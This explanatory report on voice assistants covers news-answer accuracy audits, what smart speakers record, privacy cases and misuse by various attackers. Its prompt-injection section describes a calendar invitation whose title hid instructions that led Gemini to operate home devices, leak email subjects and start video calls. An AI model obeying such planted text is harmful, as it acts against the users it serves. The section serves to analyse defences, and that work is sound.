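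The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, a widely quoted figure that covers several kinds of fault. In 31% of answers the sources were missing, wrong or didn't support the claim, and 14% lacked important context. Significant errors of fact or quotation affected 20%, which is the most relevant figure for somebody who acts on an answer. Gemini did worst overall, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, compared with 30–37% for the other three. Most of the difference came from how it handled sources. All four had similar rates of accuracy errors, between 18% and 22%.

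Some errors could have had practical consequences. Gemini told users that it would become illegal to buy disposable vapes in Britain, when the new law banned selling and supplying them. When asked about bird flu, Copilot relied on a BBC article from 2006 and claimed that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. Several assistants named Francis as the current pope weeks after his death, and Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date he died. The assistants did best on simple, stable facts. Apart from sourcing, the journalists found significant problems in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, compared with 47% of answers about the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar.

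The raters may have been strict, because they worked for broadcasters whose articles the assistants were summarising and which compete with the assistants for readers. The questions also asked each assistant to use the broadcaster's material where possible. Ordinary users seldom ask for this, and it may have led to more sourcing faults. Neither point explains factual errors such as the one about the pope's death.

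The assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in an earlier BBC study. EBU also cites tests by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, in which the share of questions chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero a year later. NewsGuard linked the change to a rise in false answers. Alexa's failures had kept most of Bickmore's participants from acting at all, but users of these newer assistants nearly always get an answer, even if it is wrong.

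People could in principle check an assistant's advice, but some of the journalists needed several hours to work through a single answer, and hardly anybody will do that at home. Only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to the links, according to *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026). Research that the BBC published alongside the study found that just over a third of British adults, and almost half of those under 35, completely trust AI to summarise information accurately.

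Among answers that the BBC rated, the share with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37% in about six months. The two rounds used different versions of the assistants and slightly different methods, so the size of the fall is uncertain. Later results are less encouraging. Markowska (2026), in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*, reported that a Polish readership research body had repeated the study and presented similar findings in January 2026. In August, Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, described chatbots that got facts right but failed on context and judgement, and so lent some legitimacy to conspiracy theories. A fact-checker can catch a wrong date more easily than a misleading emphasis, so failures of context and judgement may persist after factual errors become rarer.

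More people are relying on these answers. In the Reuters Institute's annual survey, 7% of people used AI chatbots for news in 2025. The 2026 figure was 10%, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

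## What do voice assistants record, and who gets the recordings?

A voice assistant normally sends its maker a recording of what people say after the wake word. It also sends some private conversation by accident, when the software mistakes another sound for the wake word. Researchers who tested Amazon's and Google's smart speakers in 2019 and 2020 found no sign that they recorded all the time. The evidence is firmer for worries about what happens to the recordings. Unless the customer changes the settings, Amazon keeps them indefinitely, uses them to train its software, and has staff listen to a small sample.

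### From the microphone to Amazon's servers

An Echo holds sound only in a short buffer until it detects its wake word. To study this process, Schönherr, Golla and colleagues took control of a first-generation Echo and decrypted the data it sent to Amazon (*Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, 2020).

The Echo gives each sound a score between 0 and 1 for how closely it matches the wake word. A score above 0.57 wakes the speaker. A score between 0.1 and 0.57 counts as a near miss, and the Echo sends no audio out of the house. As with Watson's buzzer, a lower threshold means fewer misses but more mistakes. The threshold drops to 0.43 while the Echo is playing music or is in a call, probably because the noise makes a real wake word harder to recognise.

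Once activated, the speaker turns on its light and starts sending sound to Amazon's servers, including about half a second from before the wake word. The servers then check for the wake word again. If they don't find it, they stop the stream within a second or two, but by then Amazon has received at least one or two seconds of speech. If the servers also detect a wake word that nobody said, they can easily receive ten seconds or more.

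By default, Amazon stores the recording and its transcript, and customers can review them in the Alexa app. Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy* explains that the speaker can also play a short tone whenever it sends sound, which helps people who can't see the light.

### Do speakers record all the time?

Smart speakers encrypt what they send, so an outsider can't simply search the data for speech, but can measure how much the speakers send and when. In *When Speakers Are All Ears*, Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020) used these measurements to look for hidden recording.

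They first left each speaker unused for a week, then asked it short questions, such as what the capital of Italy is, at least 135 times. In the idle week, an Echo Dot never sent more than 8.9 kilobytes a second to the Amazon server that handles voice requests. When somebody asked it a question, traffic to that server always peaked at 15.5 kilobytes a second or more. The researchers set a threshold halfway between these rates, at about 12.2 kilobytes a second, and treated any traffic above it as a recording being sent to Amazon.

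The researchers next played television programmes to the speakers and filmed their lights. A speaker secretly sending conversation in the usual way would show a peak in data traffic while its light was off. The peaks and lights matched every time on the Google Home Mini, in 97.6% of cases on the newer Echo Dot, and in 94.6% on the older one. The researchers could not tell whether the few mismatches came from the speakers or from their own method, but concluded that the risk of secret recording was not significant.

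The method could miss heavily compressed speech, which takes up so little data that a slow, steady stream of it could stay below the threshold. It also failed on Apple's HomePod, which sent more data when idle than for some questions. Schönherr and colleagues' work fills much of this gap for Amazon. They could read the Echo's traffic, and they confirmed that it sent sound from the microphone only while its light was on. They could not decrypt the other companies' traffic, but the pattern of data suggested that the same was true of every speaker they tested except Xiaomi's, which is sold in China. It seemed to upload sounds that nearly matched its wake word for a second check without turning on its light.

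Together, the two studies are strong evidence that Amazon's speakers did not record everything at the time. They can't rule out a fault or a later change in the software. Dubois and colleagues mention a bug that once made the Google Home Mini send sound to Google continuously.

They also found four occasions when a speaker lit up by mistake but the customer's online history showed no recording. On three of them, the data suggested that the speaker had sent sound. These were only four cases out of hundreds, but they mean that the history in the app may be incomplete.

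### How often do speakers wake by mistake?

An accidental activation is a recording started by a sound other than the wake word. Dubois and colleagues measured how often this happens by playing 134 hours of television from 12 series to seven speakers that used Alexa, Google Assistant, Siri or Microsoft's Cortana. They played everything twice in the United States and twice in Britain, where they had no Cortana speaker, and checked the subtitles to see whether anyone had said the wake word.

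Dubois and colleagues' most quoted result, 0.95 accidental activations an hour, comes from the worst combination of speaker and programme, an older Echo Dot set to the wake word "Echo" during *Riverdale*. Over all 134 hours, the worst speaker in the American tests, a Cortana model, woke by mistake at 54 different points. That count combines two playings, and most mistakes did not happen every time, so the speaker woke by mistake between once every two and a half hours and once every five. A higher figure, up to 19 times a day, appeared in TechRadar's *Your smart speaker could be listening in on your conversations by accident* and elsewhere. It came from preliminary results, which the team has since replaced with those in the published paper.

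Schönherr and colleagues placed 11 smart speakers about a metre from a loudspeaker in a soundproof room and attached a light sensor to each. They played 13 days' worth of English-language television, news and other recorded speech, then replayed each suspected trigger ten times to confirm that it could wake the smart speaker. They left out words closely related to the wake word, such as "Alexander".

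| Wake word | Accidental activations in 312 hours | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cortana | 198 | 1.6 hours |
| Alexa | 100 | 3.1 hours |
| Computer (Amazon) | 80 | 3.9 hours |
| Amazon | 67 | 4.7 hours |
| Echo (Amazon) | 43 | 7.3 hours |
| OK Google or Hey Google | 23 | 14 hours |
| Hey Siri | 9 | 35 hours |

Many of the mistakes are easy to understand. "A lesson" woke Alexa, "OK, cool" woke Google's speaker, and "a city" woke Siri. A car horn in *The Simpsons* also woke Alexa.

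The second check on the company's servers caught about half of these mistakes for most wake words, and all but 8 of 197 for Cortana. If a television plays four hours of speech a day beside an Echo set to "Alexa", the speaker wakes by mistake about 1.3 times a day at the rate in the table. If the servers catch half of these mistakes, about 230 accidental recordings a year pass the check. Ordinary conversation may cause fewer. Recordings of real dinner parties in the test material set off "Alexa" only once in 24 hours, although they contained fewer words than the other recordings.

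The two studies' results differ sharply for some products. Dubois and colleagues counted 51 accidental activations by Apple's HomePod in 134 hours, while Schönherr and colleagues found nine in 312. In one study, "Echo" caused the fewest mistakes of Amazon's four wake words, but in the other, the older Echo Dot set to "Echo" made nearly the most mistakes of any speaker. One likely reason for the differences is that Schönherr and colleagues counted only mistakes they could reproduce, whereas most of the mistakes in the other study seldom recurred. The speakers' software and the programmes played to them also differed. Both studies show that accidental activation is common, but neither is a good basis for choosing a speaker or a wake word, especially since the companies have had six years to improve their software.

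How much a smart speaker records by accident depends on how long each accidental activation lasts. In Dubois and colleagues' American tests, the typical one lasted about four seconds or less, but on the HomePod one in ten lasted at least ten seconds, which is long enough to record someone mentioning a diagnosis or a bank balance.

Unclear speech seemed to cause more accidental activations. *Narcos*, which has a lot of Spanish dialogue, produced the most per word, and strong accents and low voices also triggered them. If this holds outside the laboratory, people whose commands the software often misinterprets may also have more of their private conversation recorded.

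### How an Echo sent a conversation to a contact

In May 2018, a woman in Portland, Oregon, told a local television station that her Echo had recorded her and her husband discussing hardwood floors at home and sent the recording to one of his employees in Seattle. The employee called and warned them to unplug their Alexa devices.

Amazon confirmed that it had happened and told reporters that the Echo had misheard the conversation four times in a row:

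1. It took a word in the conversation for "Alexa" and woke up.
2. It took what followed for a request to send a message, and asked aloud whom to send it to.
3. It took more of the conversation for a name in the couple's contacts, and asked aloud whether that name was right.
4. It took something they said next for "right", and sent the recording.

The woman said the speaker had been next to her and had never asked for permission. Amazon's account is plausible, but nobody outside the company has published the logs that would confirm it.

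Amazon called the sequence unlikely, which is true of any single conversation. But the company had sold more than 100 million devices with Alexa by 2019, according to Schönherr and colleagues. If, to use invented numbers, each device woke by mistake once a day and each of the three later mistakes had a one-in-a-thousand chance, the whole sequence would follow one false wake in a billion, but it would happen somewhere about every ten days. A company with that many devices has to plan for very unlikely errors.

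The errors were probably not independent. Once the Echo had wrongly detected a request to send a message, it treated whatever it heard next as an answer. Its two questions should have stopped the message, but a background conversation can easily contain something that sounds like "right". Requiring a tap on the phone, or the wake word again, before sending a recording would have been a better check.

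### Who listens to the recordings?

In 2019, news reports revealed that people working for the makers of voice assistants listened to customers' recordings to transcribe and label them. Dubois and colleagues note that some of these workers were contractors and that some of the recordings were private and intimate. The companies did this because speech recognition software learns from correctly transcribed examples. But many customers did not know that anybody might hear them, and many companies paused the work after an uproar.

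Human review was especially troubling when a speaker had been activated by accident. Unlike a person who asks for the weather, someone whose argument sets off the speaker has not chosen to speak to the company. Visitors have agreed to even less, since they may never have seen the privacy policy that the owner accepted.

Amazon still has people review recordings. It describes the sample as "extremely small" but gives no number, and even a tiny share of the requests from hundreds of millions of devices could be a lot of recordings. Amazon says customers can choose in the settings whether it may use their recordings this way.

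Apple and Google both faced class actions over accidental recordings. Apple agreed in January 2025 to pay $95 million to settle claims that Siri had recorded private conversations and that Apple had disclosed them to others. Google agreed a year later to pay $68 million to settle similar claims about Google Assistant, subject to a judge's approval. Both companies denied wrongdoing, so the settlements don't establish the most alarming allegation, that private conversations overheard by mistake had led to targeted advertisements.

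### Advertisers, developers and the police

Amazon openly uses people's Alexa requests to choose advertisements for them. For example, Amazon says that someone who orders paper towels or asks for recipe ideas may then see or hear advertisements for cleaning products or cooking utensils. Customers can turn this off, but they will still get less personal advertisements.

Using a deliberate request in this way is very different from listening in on a household to find out what it might buy. Many people suspect that assistants do listen in, because they have seen an advertisement soon after a related conversation. The traffic studies are evidence against constant listening, and coincidence is a reasonable explanation, since people see so many advertisements and remember the striking ones.

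Schönherr and colleagues found a less obvious way an Echo could reveal what people watch. To avoid being woken by television commercials, the speaker stores audio "fingerprints" of current advertisements and ignores a wake word that comes from one of them. It also reports to Amazon which fingerprints it has matched. The researchers warn that Amazon could use these reports to infer what a household watches, but they present no evidence that it does.

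Skill developers don't receive voice recordings, though they may receive transcripts. Amazon also gives them an advertising ID, a code that lets them recognise a returning customer without knowing the customer's name. Customers can reset this code and tell developers not to use it for personalised advertising, but it is up to the developers to comply.

The police can sometimes get recordings too. In an Arkansas murder case, Amazon at first resisted a warrant for recordings from the suspect's Echo, then handed them over in 2017 when he consented. Prosecutors later dropped the charge. An Echo is unlikely to have recorded a crime unless somebody activated it during the crime, deliberately or by accident, but its history can show when a person was at home and awake. Amazon can't hand over recordings it has already deleted, so how long it keeps them matters even to people who trust the company.

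### The case over children's recordings

In 2023, the American government accused Amazon of keeping children's voice recordings indefinitely and misleading customers about deletion. The Department of Justice brought the case on behalf of the Federal Trade Commission, the country's consumer protection agency, partly under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). The rules that implement this law require companies to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from children under 13 and to delete the data when a parent asks. Companies may keep the data only as long as they reasonably need it for the purpose for which they collected it.

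More than 800,000 children had their own Alexa profiles, which were linked to a parent's account and contained the child's name, birth date and gender. According to the FTC, Amazon broke the rules in three ways. It kept children's recordings forever unless a parent intervened. When parents asked for deletion, it deleted the recordings but kept the transcripts in other databases. And because it did not do what it had promised, its notice to parents about how to have the data deleted was not truthful.

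The complaint also covered adults. Amazon had kept transcripts of their deleted recordings, along with location records collected by the Alexa app. The company discovered the problem with location records in early 2018, began correcting it in September 2019, and did not fully solve it until early 2022. For at least a year, 30,000 employees had access to customers' voice recordings, and many of them did not need it for their work.

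Amazon had a commercial reason to keep the children's recordings. Children speak differently from adults, so the recordings were valuable for training Alexa to understand them. Better recognition helps children too, but the FTC held that this did not justify keeping the data forever. Its director of consumer protection said that COPPA certainly does not let companies do so to train algorithms.

Amazon settled and paid a $25 million penalty. Divided among 800,000 profiles, that is about $31 a child, a very small sum for a company of Amazon's size. The other terms may matter more. According to the Justice Department's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty*, the court's order requires Amazon to:

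- delete child profiles that nobody has used for 18 months, unless a parent asks to keep them
- delete voice and location data when a customer asks, and children's data when a parent asks
- tell customers how long it keeps their data and how they can delete it
- stop misrepresenting how it handles these data

The order also bans Amazon from creating or improving products with data that customers have asked it to delete. The terms the government announced set no fixed limit on how long Amazon may keep the recordings of a child who continues to use Alexa.

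Amazon denied breaking the law. It said it had obtained parents' consent, discussed its approach with the FTC before launching the children's service, and kept recordings so that parents could see how their children used Alexa. Parents could already delete recordings or choose not to save them. The case never went to trial, so no court ruled on whether the allegations were true. But in its reply, Amazon described its deletion controls in general terms and did not address the charge that transcripts had survived deletion, which was the most serious one for anyone who had relied on the delete button.

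### What changed with Alexa+

On 28 March 2025, Amazon removed a setting called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", which had kept the audio of requests on the speaker and processed it there. SlashGear's *Amazon's New Policy Change Might Make You Throw Out Your Alexa Device* dates the feature to 2021. Amazon said it removed the setting because its new language-model features needed the computing power of its servers.

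Amazon removed the only setting that let people talk to an Echo without sending Amazon their voice, just as Alexa was beginning to handle much more personal information. Headlines made the change sound larger than it was. The title of Reid (2025), *Everything you say to an Alexa speaker will now be sent*, is accurate for requests made to Alexa, but a reader could easily take it to include every conversation in the room. The speaker still waits for its wake word. Few people lost anything, according to SecurityWeek's *Amazon Ends Little-Used Privacy Feature That Let Echo Users Opt Out*, because the setting worked on only three models, in English and in the United States, and fewer than 0.03% of customers used it.

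Amazon moved those customers to "Don't save recordings". Under this setting, the audio still goes to Amazon, which deletes it after processing the request but keeps the transcript for 30 days after the last exchange in that conversation. The setting also turns off voice ID, which lets Alexa tell members of a household apart, and Reid notes that customers therefore lose personalised features.

Alexa+ also listens more often without the wake word. Amazon turns on Follow Up Mode for everyone who joins Alexa+ with a compatible device. After a reply, the user can keep talking without repeating "Alexa", and a light shows when the device is listening. This makes conversation much easier, but if people turn to each other after Alexa answers, the device has no wake word to help it distinguish their next remark from a request. The accidental activation rates from 2020 don't cover this, so it is unclear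 how much more private conversation Alexa+ records. Researchers could find out by repeating those experiments with Follow Up Mode on.

The new assistant can also draw on notes, calendars, emails, documents the customer has shared, and linked accounts. It remembers preferences, such as a liking for Thai food, and may pass relevant details to a skill's developer. In an example from Amazon, a customer asks a music service for a holiday playlist, and Alexa sends the service information about earlier conversations on snorkelling gear and beaches. This is harmless, but it would be much more intrusive if the earlier conversation had been about an illness, and customers can't easily foresee which details Alexa will pass on.

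### How much do the privacy controls help?

The microphone button gives the most complete protection. According to Amazon, it cuts the power to the microphones and turns on a red light, so a software error cannot start a recording. But the speaker then cannot take voice commands, and somebody has to remember to press the button before a private conversation begins. Alorini, Wu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 speaker users in Saudi Arabia for *Unplug, Mute, Avoid* and found that they unplugged their speakers, muted them or avoided talking to them.

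Customers can delete a recording only after Amazon already has it. Deletion, if it works, prevents later review and later requests from the police, but Amazon may keep records of what Alexa did in response, the products a customer searched for, and copies stripped of identifying details. It also keeps any model it has already trained on the recording. Earlier deletion therefore gives more protection. Amazon lets customers set recordings and transcripts to delete automatically after three or 18 months. The three-month setting takes a minute or two to choose and is a sensible compromise for most people.

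Default settings affect how long a voice assistant keeps recordings. In a Canadian audit, *Balancing Usability and Compliance in AI Smart Devices*, De Clark, Bobkova and Shrestha (2026) set up Alexa, Google Home and Siri with new accounts in autumn 2025 and scored their privacy controls for ease of use and compliance with Canadian privacy law. The overall scores were close, at 0.91 out of 1 for Siri, 0.90 for Google Home and 0.84 for Alexa. Alexa's settings were easy to find, but it kept recordings and transcripts indefinitely unless the user changed the settings. Turning off the voice history could take up to 36 hours to work, so one of the young people who tried the settings could reasonably have thought it was already off.

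The scores are only a rough guide, since three evaluators agreed on them through discussion and only three young adults tested the settings. The finding about indefinite storage doesn't depend on sample size, because it describes how Amazon sets up a new account.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, adopted guidelines on voice assistants in 2021. Under these guidelines, a company breaks the EU's legal limits on storage if it keeps personal data until the user asks for deletion. It does not need separate consent to process a request that somebody has made, but it does need consent to use data from the device for other purposes, such as advertising or improving its software. If it discovers that it has recorded somebody by accident, it should delete the data unless it has a legal basis for keeping them. The guidelines interpret existing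 law, so they help customers only where regulators enforce them.

Companies mostly offer tools for managing data they have already collected. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, compared 117 academic papers on smart home privacy with the public documents for 86 devices. The papers concentrated on preventing collection, while the manufacturers mainly described ways to delete data, along with some mute buttons and local processing. The researchers also criticise many of the academic proposals for ignoring cost and not being tested in real homes.

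Processing requests on the device would help more than deleting recordings, since a company can't review, lose or hand over a recording it never received. People seem to care whether their data leaves the home. *Privacy across the boundary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 412 Chinese users in which perceived risk rose sharply when data left the home, and again when the assistant's provider passed it to another company. Promises to make the data anonymous did little to reassure users, largely because they doubted that companies would keep them.

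A language model that can book a repair or search years of email needs more computing power than a cheap speaker has, so it may be a long time before everything runs in the house. Checking the wake word takes far less computing power. Dubois and colleagues suggest that manufacturers move the second check from their servers to the speaker, so that audio from the false wakes it catches would never leave the room. They also suggest letting owners choose how sensitive the speaker is, which Google began to offer in April 2020. A less sensitive speaker makes fewer accidental recordings, but its owner may sometimes have to repeat "Hey Google."

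## Who can misuse a voice assistant, and what stops them?

People who live with a voice assistant are best placed to misuse it, because a smart speaker will usually accept commands from any voice in the room. Researchers have also controlled speakers with ultrasound and laser light, but these attacks are difficult and there is little sign that criminals use them. Assistants built on language models are easier for strangers to attack, because an attacker can hide instructions in an email or a calendar invitation without going near the house.

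### People in the home

Anyone in the home can misuse a speaker without equipment or expertise. In January 2017, American news outlets reported that a six-year-old in Dallas had ordered a dollhouse and several pounds of cookies through her family's Echo. When a San Diego television station repeated the story, some viewers complained that the presenter's words had set off their own speakers.

Owners can turn off voice purchasing or require a spoken code. Some speakers also try to recognise who is talking. *Light Commands* (Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues, 2020) found that Amazon's and Google's speakers blocked purchases by an unfamiliar voice but let it unlock a door, probably because the companies needed to know whose account to charge. For the household, the door matters far more, since an unwanted purchase can be returned.

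Partners can do more serious harm. One person often buys and installs the devices and links them all to a single account, which lets that person control them from a phone anywhere. The account holder can read the history of what everyone has asked Alexa. Alexa's Drop In feature lets approved contacts open a live connection to a speaker. This helps people check on an elderly parent, but it works just as well for listening to a partner.

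The New York Times reported on this kind of abuse in 2018, after interviewing more than 30 people, including victims, lawyers and shelter workers. Victims described an air conditioner that switched itself off, a front-door code that changed every day and a doorbell that rang when nobody was there. Most of these cases involved connected devices in general, but a voice assistant lets one account control many such devices. The interviews can't show how common the abuse is.

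Most security features don't stop an abusive partner, because they are designed to keep out people without permission, and he has it. Voice recognition would correctly identify him as the owner. Giving each adult a separate account and an easy way to see who controls every device would help more. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 86 smart home devices and found that manufacturers' public documents did not mention the newer access controls that researchers have proposed. Removing an abuser's access can alert him, so a victim may need advice from a domestic abuse service before changing anything.

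### People nearby

An outsider can give a smart speaker commands through any sound that reaches it, and television is the simplest route. In 2017 Burger King broadcast an advertisement that deliberately activated Google Home speakers and made them read out a description of its Whopper burger. Within hours, Google stopped the speakers from responding to the advertisement. Nobody was hurt, but the advertisement gave commands to strangers' speakers on a larger scale than any laboratory attack has.

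Other attacks use sounds too high-pitched for people to hear. *DolphinAttack* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) converted spoken commands into ultrasound, and imperfections in the microphone's electronics turned part of it back into speech. The researchers tested 16 devices and seven speech recognition systems, including Siri and Alexa, and succeeded with nearly all of them.

The range was short, from 2 to 175 centimetres depending on the device, and 165 centimetres for an Amazon Echo. Noise also interfered. An Apple Watch recognised an inaudible command to turn on airplane mode every time in an office, but only 30% of the time in street noise. *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017), by a second team, describes an attack on an Echo from more than two metres away, and later researchers managed about 7.6 metres in open space. A burglar close enough to attack a kitchen speaker is often already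 in the house, so the attack makes more sense against a phone on a café table.

Sugawara and colleagues used light to send commands from much further away. They discovered that the small microphones in phones and speakers respond to a laser beam of suitably varying brightness as if it were sound. All 17 devices they tested accepted commands this way, and two speakers still did so at 110 metres, the length of the longest corridor available. In a more realistic test, the team controlled a Google Home behind a closed double-glazed window from a tower 75 metres away.

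The attack's success depended heavily on distance. A Google Home Mini recognised 39 of 40 commands at 20 metres, 27 of 40 at 25 metres and none at 27 metres. When the attack worked, the researchers could open garage doors, shop at the owner's expense and unlock some cars, but they could not drive the cars away.

The attacker needs a clear view of the microphone and must aim the laser carefully, and the owner may notice the speaker light up or reply. On their website, Light Commands, the researchers report no sign that anyone had used the method maliciously. That is reassuring, but an attack could go unnoticed, because a householder who found a door unlocked would have little reason to suspect a laser.

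Amazon first responded by reminding customers that they could set a spoken code for shopping or mute the microphone, according to TechBeacon's *Alexa! Don’t listen to that silent laser*. A year later, Higgins, in Dark Reading's *Alexa, Disarm the Victim's Home Security System*, quoted one of the researchers as saying Amazon had updated Alexa to prevent attackers from guessing codes. Newer speakers also had a cover over the microphone, but the researchers did not know whether their work was the reason.

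### Developers of skills

A malicious developer only needs to get a skill into Amazon's store and then either persuade people to use it or have Alexa choose it for them. The developer could then use the skill to ask for passwords or personal details in what sounds like Alexa's voice.

Amazon reviews skills before publishing them, but researchers have found the review easy to pass. For *Dangerous Skills Got Certified* (2020), Cheng, Wilson and colleagues submitted 234 skills that broke Amazon's rules, and Amazon approved them all. In 2019 the German company Security Research Labs got harmless-looking apps, such as horoscopes, into Amazon's and Google's stores. Some kept listening after they seemed to have finished, and others asked for the user's password. Amazon and Google removed the apps and said they had added safeguards against such behaviour.

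An Alexa skill runs mostly on its developer's servers, so the developer can change what it does after Amazon approves it. Lentzsch, Shah and colleagues pointed this out in *Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?* (2021), a study of about 90,000 skills. They also showed that a developer could publish a skill under a well-known company's name.

Another trick, which Sugawara and colleagues call skill squatting, exploits speech recognition errors. A malicious skill takes a name that Alexa is likely to confuse with a popular one, and some of the popular skill's users reach it by mistake. Lentzsch and colleagues found no substantial abuse of this kind in the real store. These studies are at least five years old, so they don't establish how strict Amazon's review is now. But a skill runs on somebody else's server and can change after Amazon reviews it, so it is safer to limit the information and devices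 it can reach.

### Strangers who can send a message

Prompt injection is text planted in an email, web page or invitation that a language model wrongly treats as an instruction. It works because the model receives the user's request, the developer's rules and any outside text as one stream of words, and cannot reliably distinguish instructions from other text. *Skill-Inject* (2026), a study of AI agents, also attributes these attacks to a failure to separate instructions from data. The original Alexa had less of this problem because it read calendar entries aloud without searching them for commands.

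*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) showed that a stranger could manipulate Google's Gemini assistants with little more than the victim's email address. The attacker sent a calendar invitation with instructions in its title. When the user asked about upcoming events, Gemini read the title along with the rest of the calendar. In the home demonstration, the instructions made Gemini operate devices in the home after the user thanked it, as Engadget's *Researchers hacked Google Gemini to take control of a smart home* explained.

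Wired's *Hackers Hijacked Google’s Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025) described an attack in a Tel Aviv flat that turned off the lights, rolled up the shutters and switched on the boiler. The researchers attacked only their own accounts. Their 14 scenarios also included deleting calendar events, revealing email subject lines, finding the user's rough location and starting a video call that showed the user to the attacker. Some of these worked only on Android phones, where Gemini could open other apps.

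Nassi and colleagues rated 10 of the 14 threats (71%, though the paper gives 73%) as high risk or worse. The ratings reflect how easy an attack is and how much harm it could do, not how often it happens. Opening the windows counted as critical because somebody outside could then photograph the user at home. A burglar could also climb in. Either would have to know where the victim lives and be there at the right moment. Stealing information is a more practical crime because the attacker can do it from another country and target thousands of people at once.

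Google learned of the attacks in February 2025. It called them "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed them on working products. But it treated them as a priority and introduced several defences. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) lists software that looks for malicious instructions, reminders to the model to stick to the user's task, the removal of suspicious links, and requests for confirmation before risky actions. Google also tells users when it has blocked an attack.

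In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes for Google that indirect prompt injection is not something "you 'solve' and move on". He reports that attacks on Gemini now succeed less often, but gives no figures, so outsiders can't judge how much risk remains. Engadget reported in 2025 that such attacks were "exceedingly rare" in practice. Attackers may become more interested as assistants gain access to payments and more people's email.

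### Can an assistant tell a command from the television?

Newer assistants may also watch and listen to a room, where words can look like a command even if nobody planted them. In *PromptShield Home*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) acted out and recorded scenes in a home with a speaker, cameras and a television. In 14 of the 17 scenes they scored, the assistant was not supposed to act on its own, for example because somebody was talking to another person or a command came from the television. The other three called for action, and one showed a real fall.

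The researchers judged that simple detectors, which react to a wake word or a body lying on the floor, would have acted in all 17 scenes, although only three required action. They then tried nine setups of language models that can process images or sound. Eight of the nine acted wrongly in at most one of the other 14 scenes. But eight of the nine also took none of the three necessary actions, and all nine missed the fall.

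A program that never did anything would have been right in 14 of 17 scenes (82%), the same as the best score of any arrangement. Companies that report how rarely their assistant acts on false commands should therefore also report how often it carries out real ones.

Three necessary actions are far too few to give a reliable rate, and the models were not the ones in Alexa+ or Gemini. The researchers also predicted the simple detectors' results without running any. They suggest using a motion sensor to notice a possible fall and a language model to rule out false alarms such as yoga. Always choosing the better of the two methods would have been right in 16 of 17 scenes, but nobody has built software that can make that choice.

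### What each defence stops

No single defence works against all four groups. Voice recognition and spoken codes, for example, check who is speaking, so they don't stop an instruction that arrives by email after the real owner has started the conversation.

| Defence | Helps against | Does not stop | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising the owner's voice | Children, guests, television | Copies of the voice, planted text, an abusive owner | May reject the owner or a welcome guest |
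| Detecting live speech | Recordings and loudspeakers | Anyone speaking in the room, planted text | Rejects some real commands |
| Spoken code | People who don't know it | Anyone who has overheard it | One more thing to remember and say |
| Confirmation | Actions the user did not expect | An attacker who can also answer | An extra step each time |
| Separate permissions | Damage beyond what each person or skill may do | Misuse of whatever they allow | Time to set up, less convenience |
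| Limits on outside text | Planted instructions | Anyone speaking to the device | Blocks some useful tasks |

When Sugawara and colleagues tested voice recognition on phones and tablets, the devices checked only the wake word, so a different voice could say the rest of the command. They also found a ready-made synthetic voice close enough to the owner's to fool each of the four devices they tried. Voice copying has improved since, and the checks may have too, but a voice is hard to keep secret.

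Software can check whether a command came from a living person or a loudspeaker. Meng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Your Microphone Array Retains Your Identity*, did this by comparing the sound reaching a smart speaker's several microphones. Their system was right 99.84% of the time on their own recordings and 97.78% on another team's. Earlier methods often required extra sensors or made the user hold a phone close to the face. According to *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (2023), one detector caught 99% of ultrasonic commands.

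The small difference between Meng's two figures would matter at home. If the system rejected genuine commands at its overall error rate, someone who gives 18 commands a day would have one rejected about every five weeks at 99.84% accuracy, but every two and a half days at 97.78%. Such a check could also reject commands from disabled people who speak through a synthesiser, and they have more reason than most to want a voice-controlled door.

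A device may also detect a laser by comparing the signals from its microphones, because a single beam reaches only one of them. But *Laser-Based Command Injection Attacks on Voice-Controlled Microphone Arrays* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2024) studies attacks on devices with several microphones, so manufacturers should not rely on this comparison alone.

A spoken code offers little protection unless the system limits wrong guesses. With three attempts at a random four-digit code, an intruder has a 3 in 10,000 chance. Alexa had such a limit in 2020, but Google left this to the makers of locks and cars. One popular smart lock set no limit, and Sugawara's program opened it by trying codes until one worked. Requiring a code for some commands also does little good when others need none. For example, a garage door often opened without a code even though the front door required one.

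Asking the user to confirm an action helps against both laser commands and planted text, provided that the user pays attention to the question. Confirmation is safer on a separate channel, such as the owner's phone, because an intruder who can speak to the device unnoticed can also say "yes" but can't tap the phone.

The most promising defence against prompt injection is to limit what an assistant can do after it reads outside text, because the limits still work when the model fails to recognise a malicious instruction. Ordinary software outside the model can require the user's approval before an assistant that has read an email or invitation opens a window or sends data elsewhere. The drawback is that users would have to approve each step even when they want the assistant to act on a message, such as one from a plumber proposing a new time.

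Nassi and colleagues recommend this kind of rule along with several others, such as running the request twice, with and without the outside text, and asking the user if the resulting actions differ. They calculate that the full set of defences would reduce every risk to medium or below, but they did not test this by attacking a protected assistant. Instead, they scored how hard an attack would be with the defences in place, using six factors. The scores averaged 1.17, and an attack counts as moderately likely at 1.2. One factor already had the top score, but one more point on any of the other five would have put the most damaging attacks back in the high-risk group.

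They also advise users to switch off connections they don't need. A person who never opens the shutters by voice loses nothing by disconnecting them, and no invitation can then open them through the assistant.

### What the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires

Manufacturers currently decide whether to provide most of these defences. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of connected products, will make some basic protections compulsory. It covers both the device and the maker's online services that the device depends on, which is important for assistants because most of their processing happens on servers.

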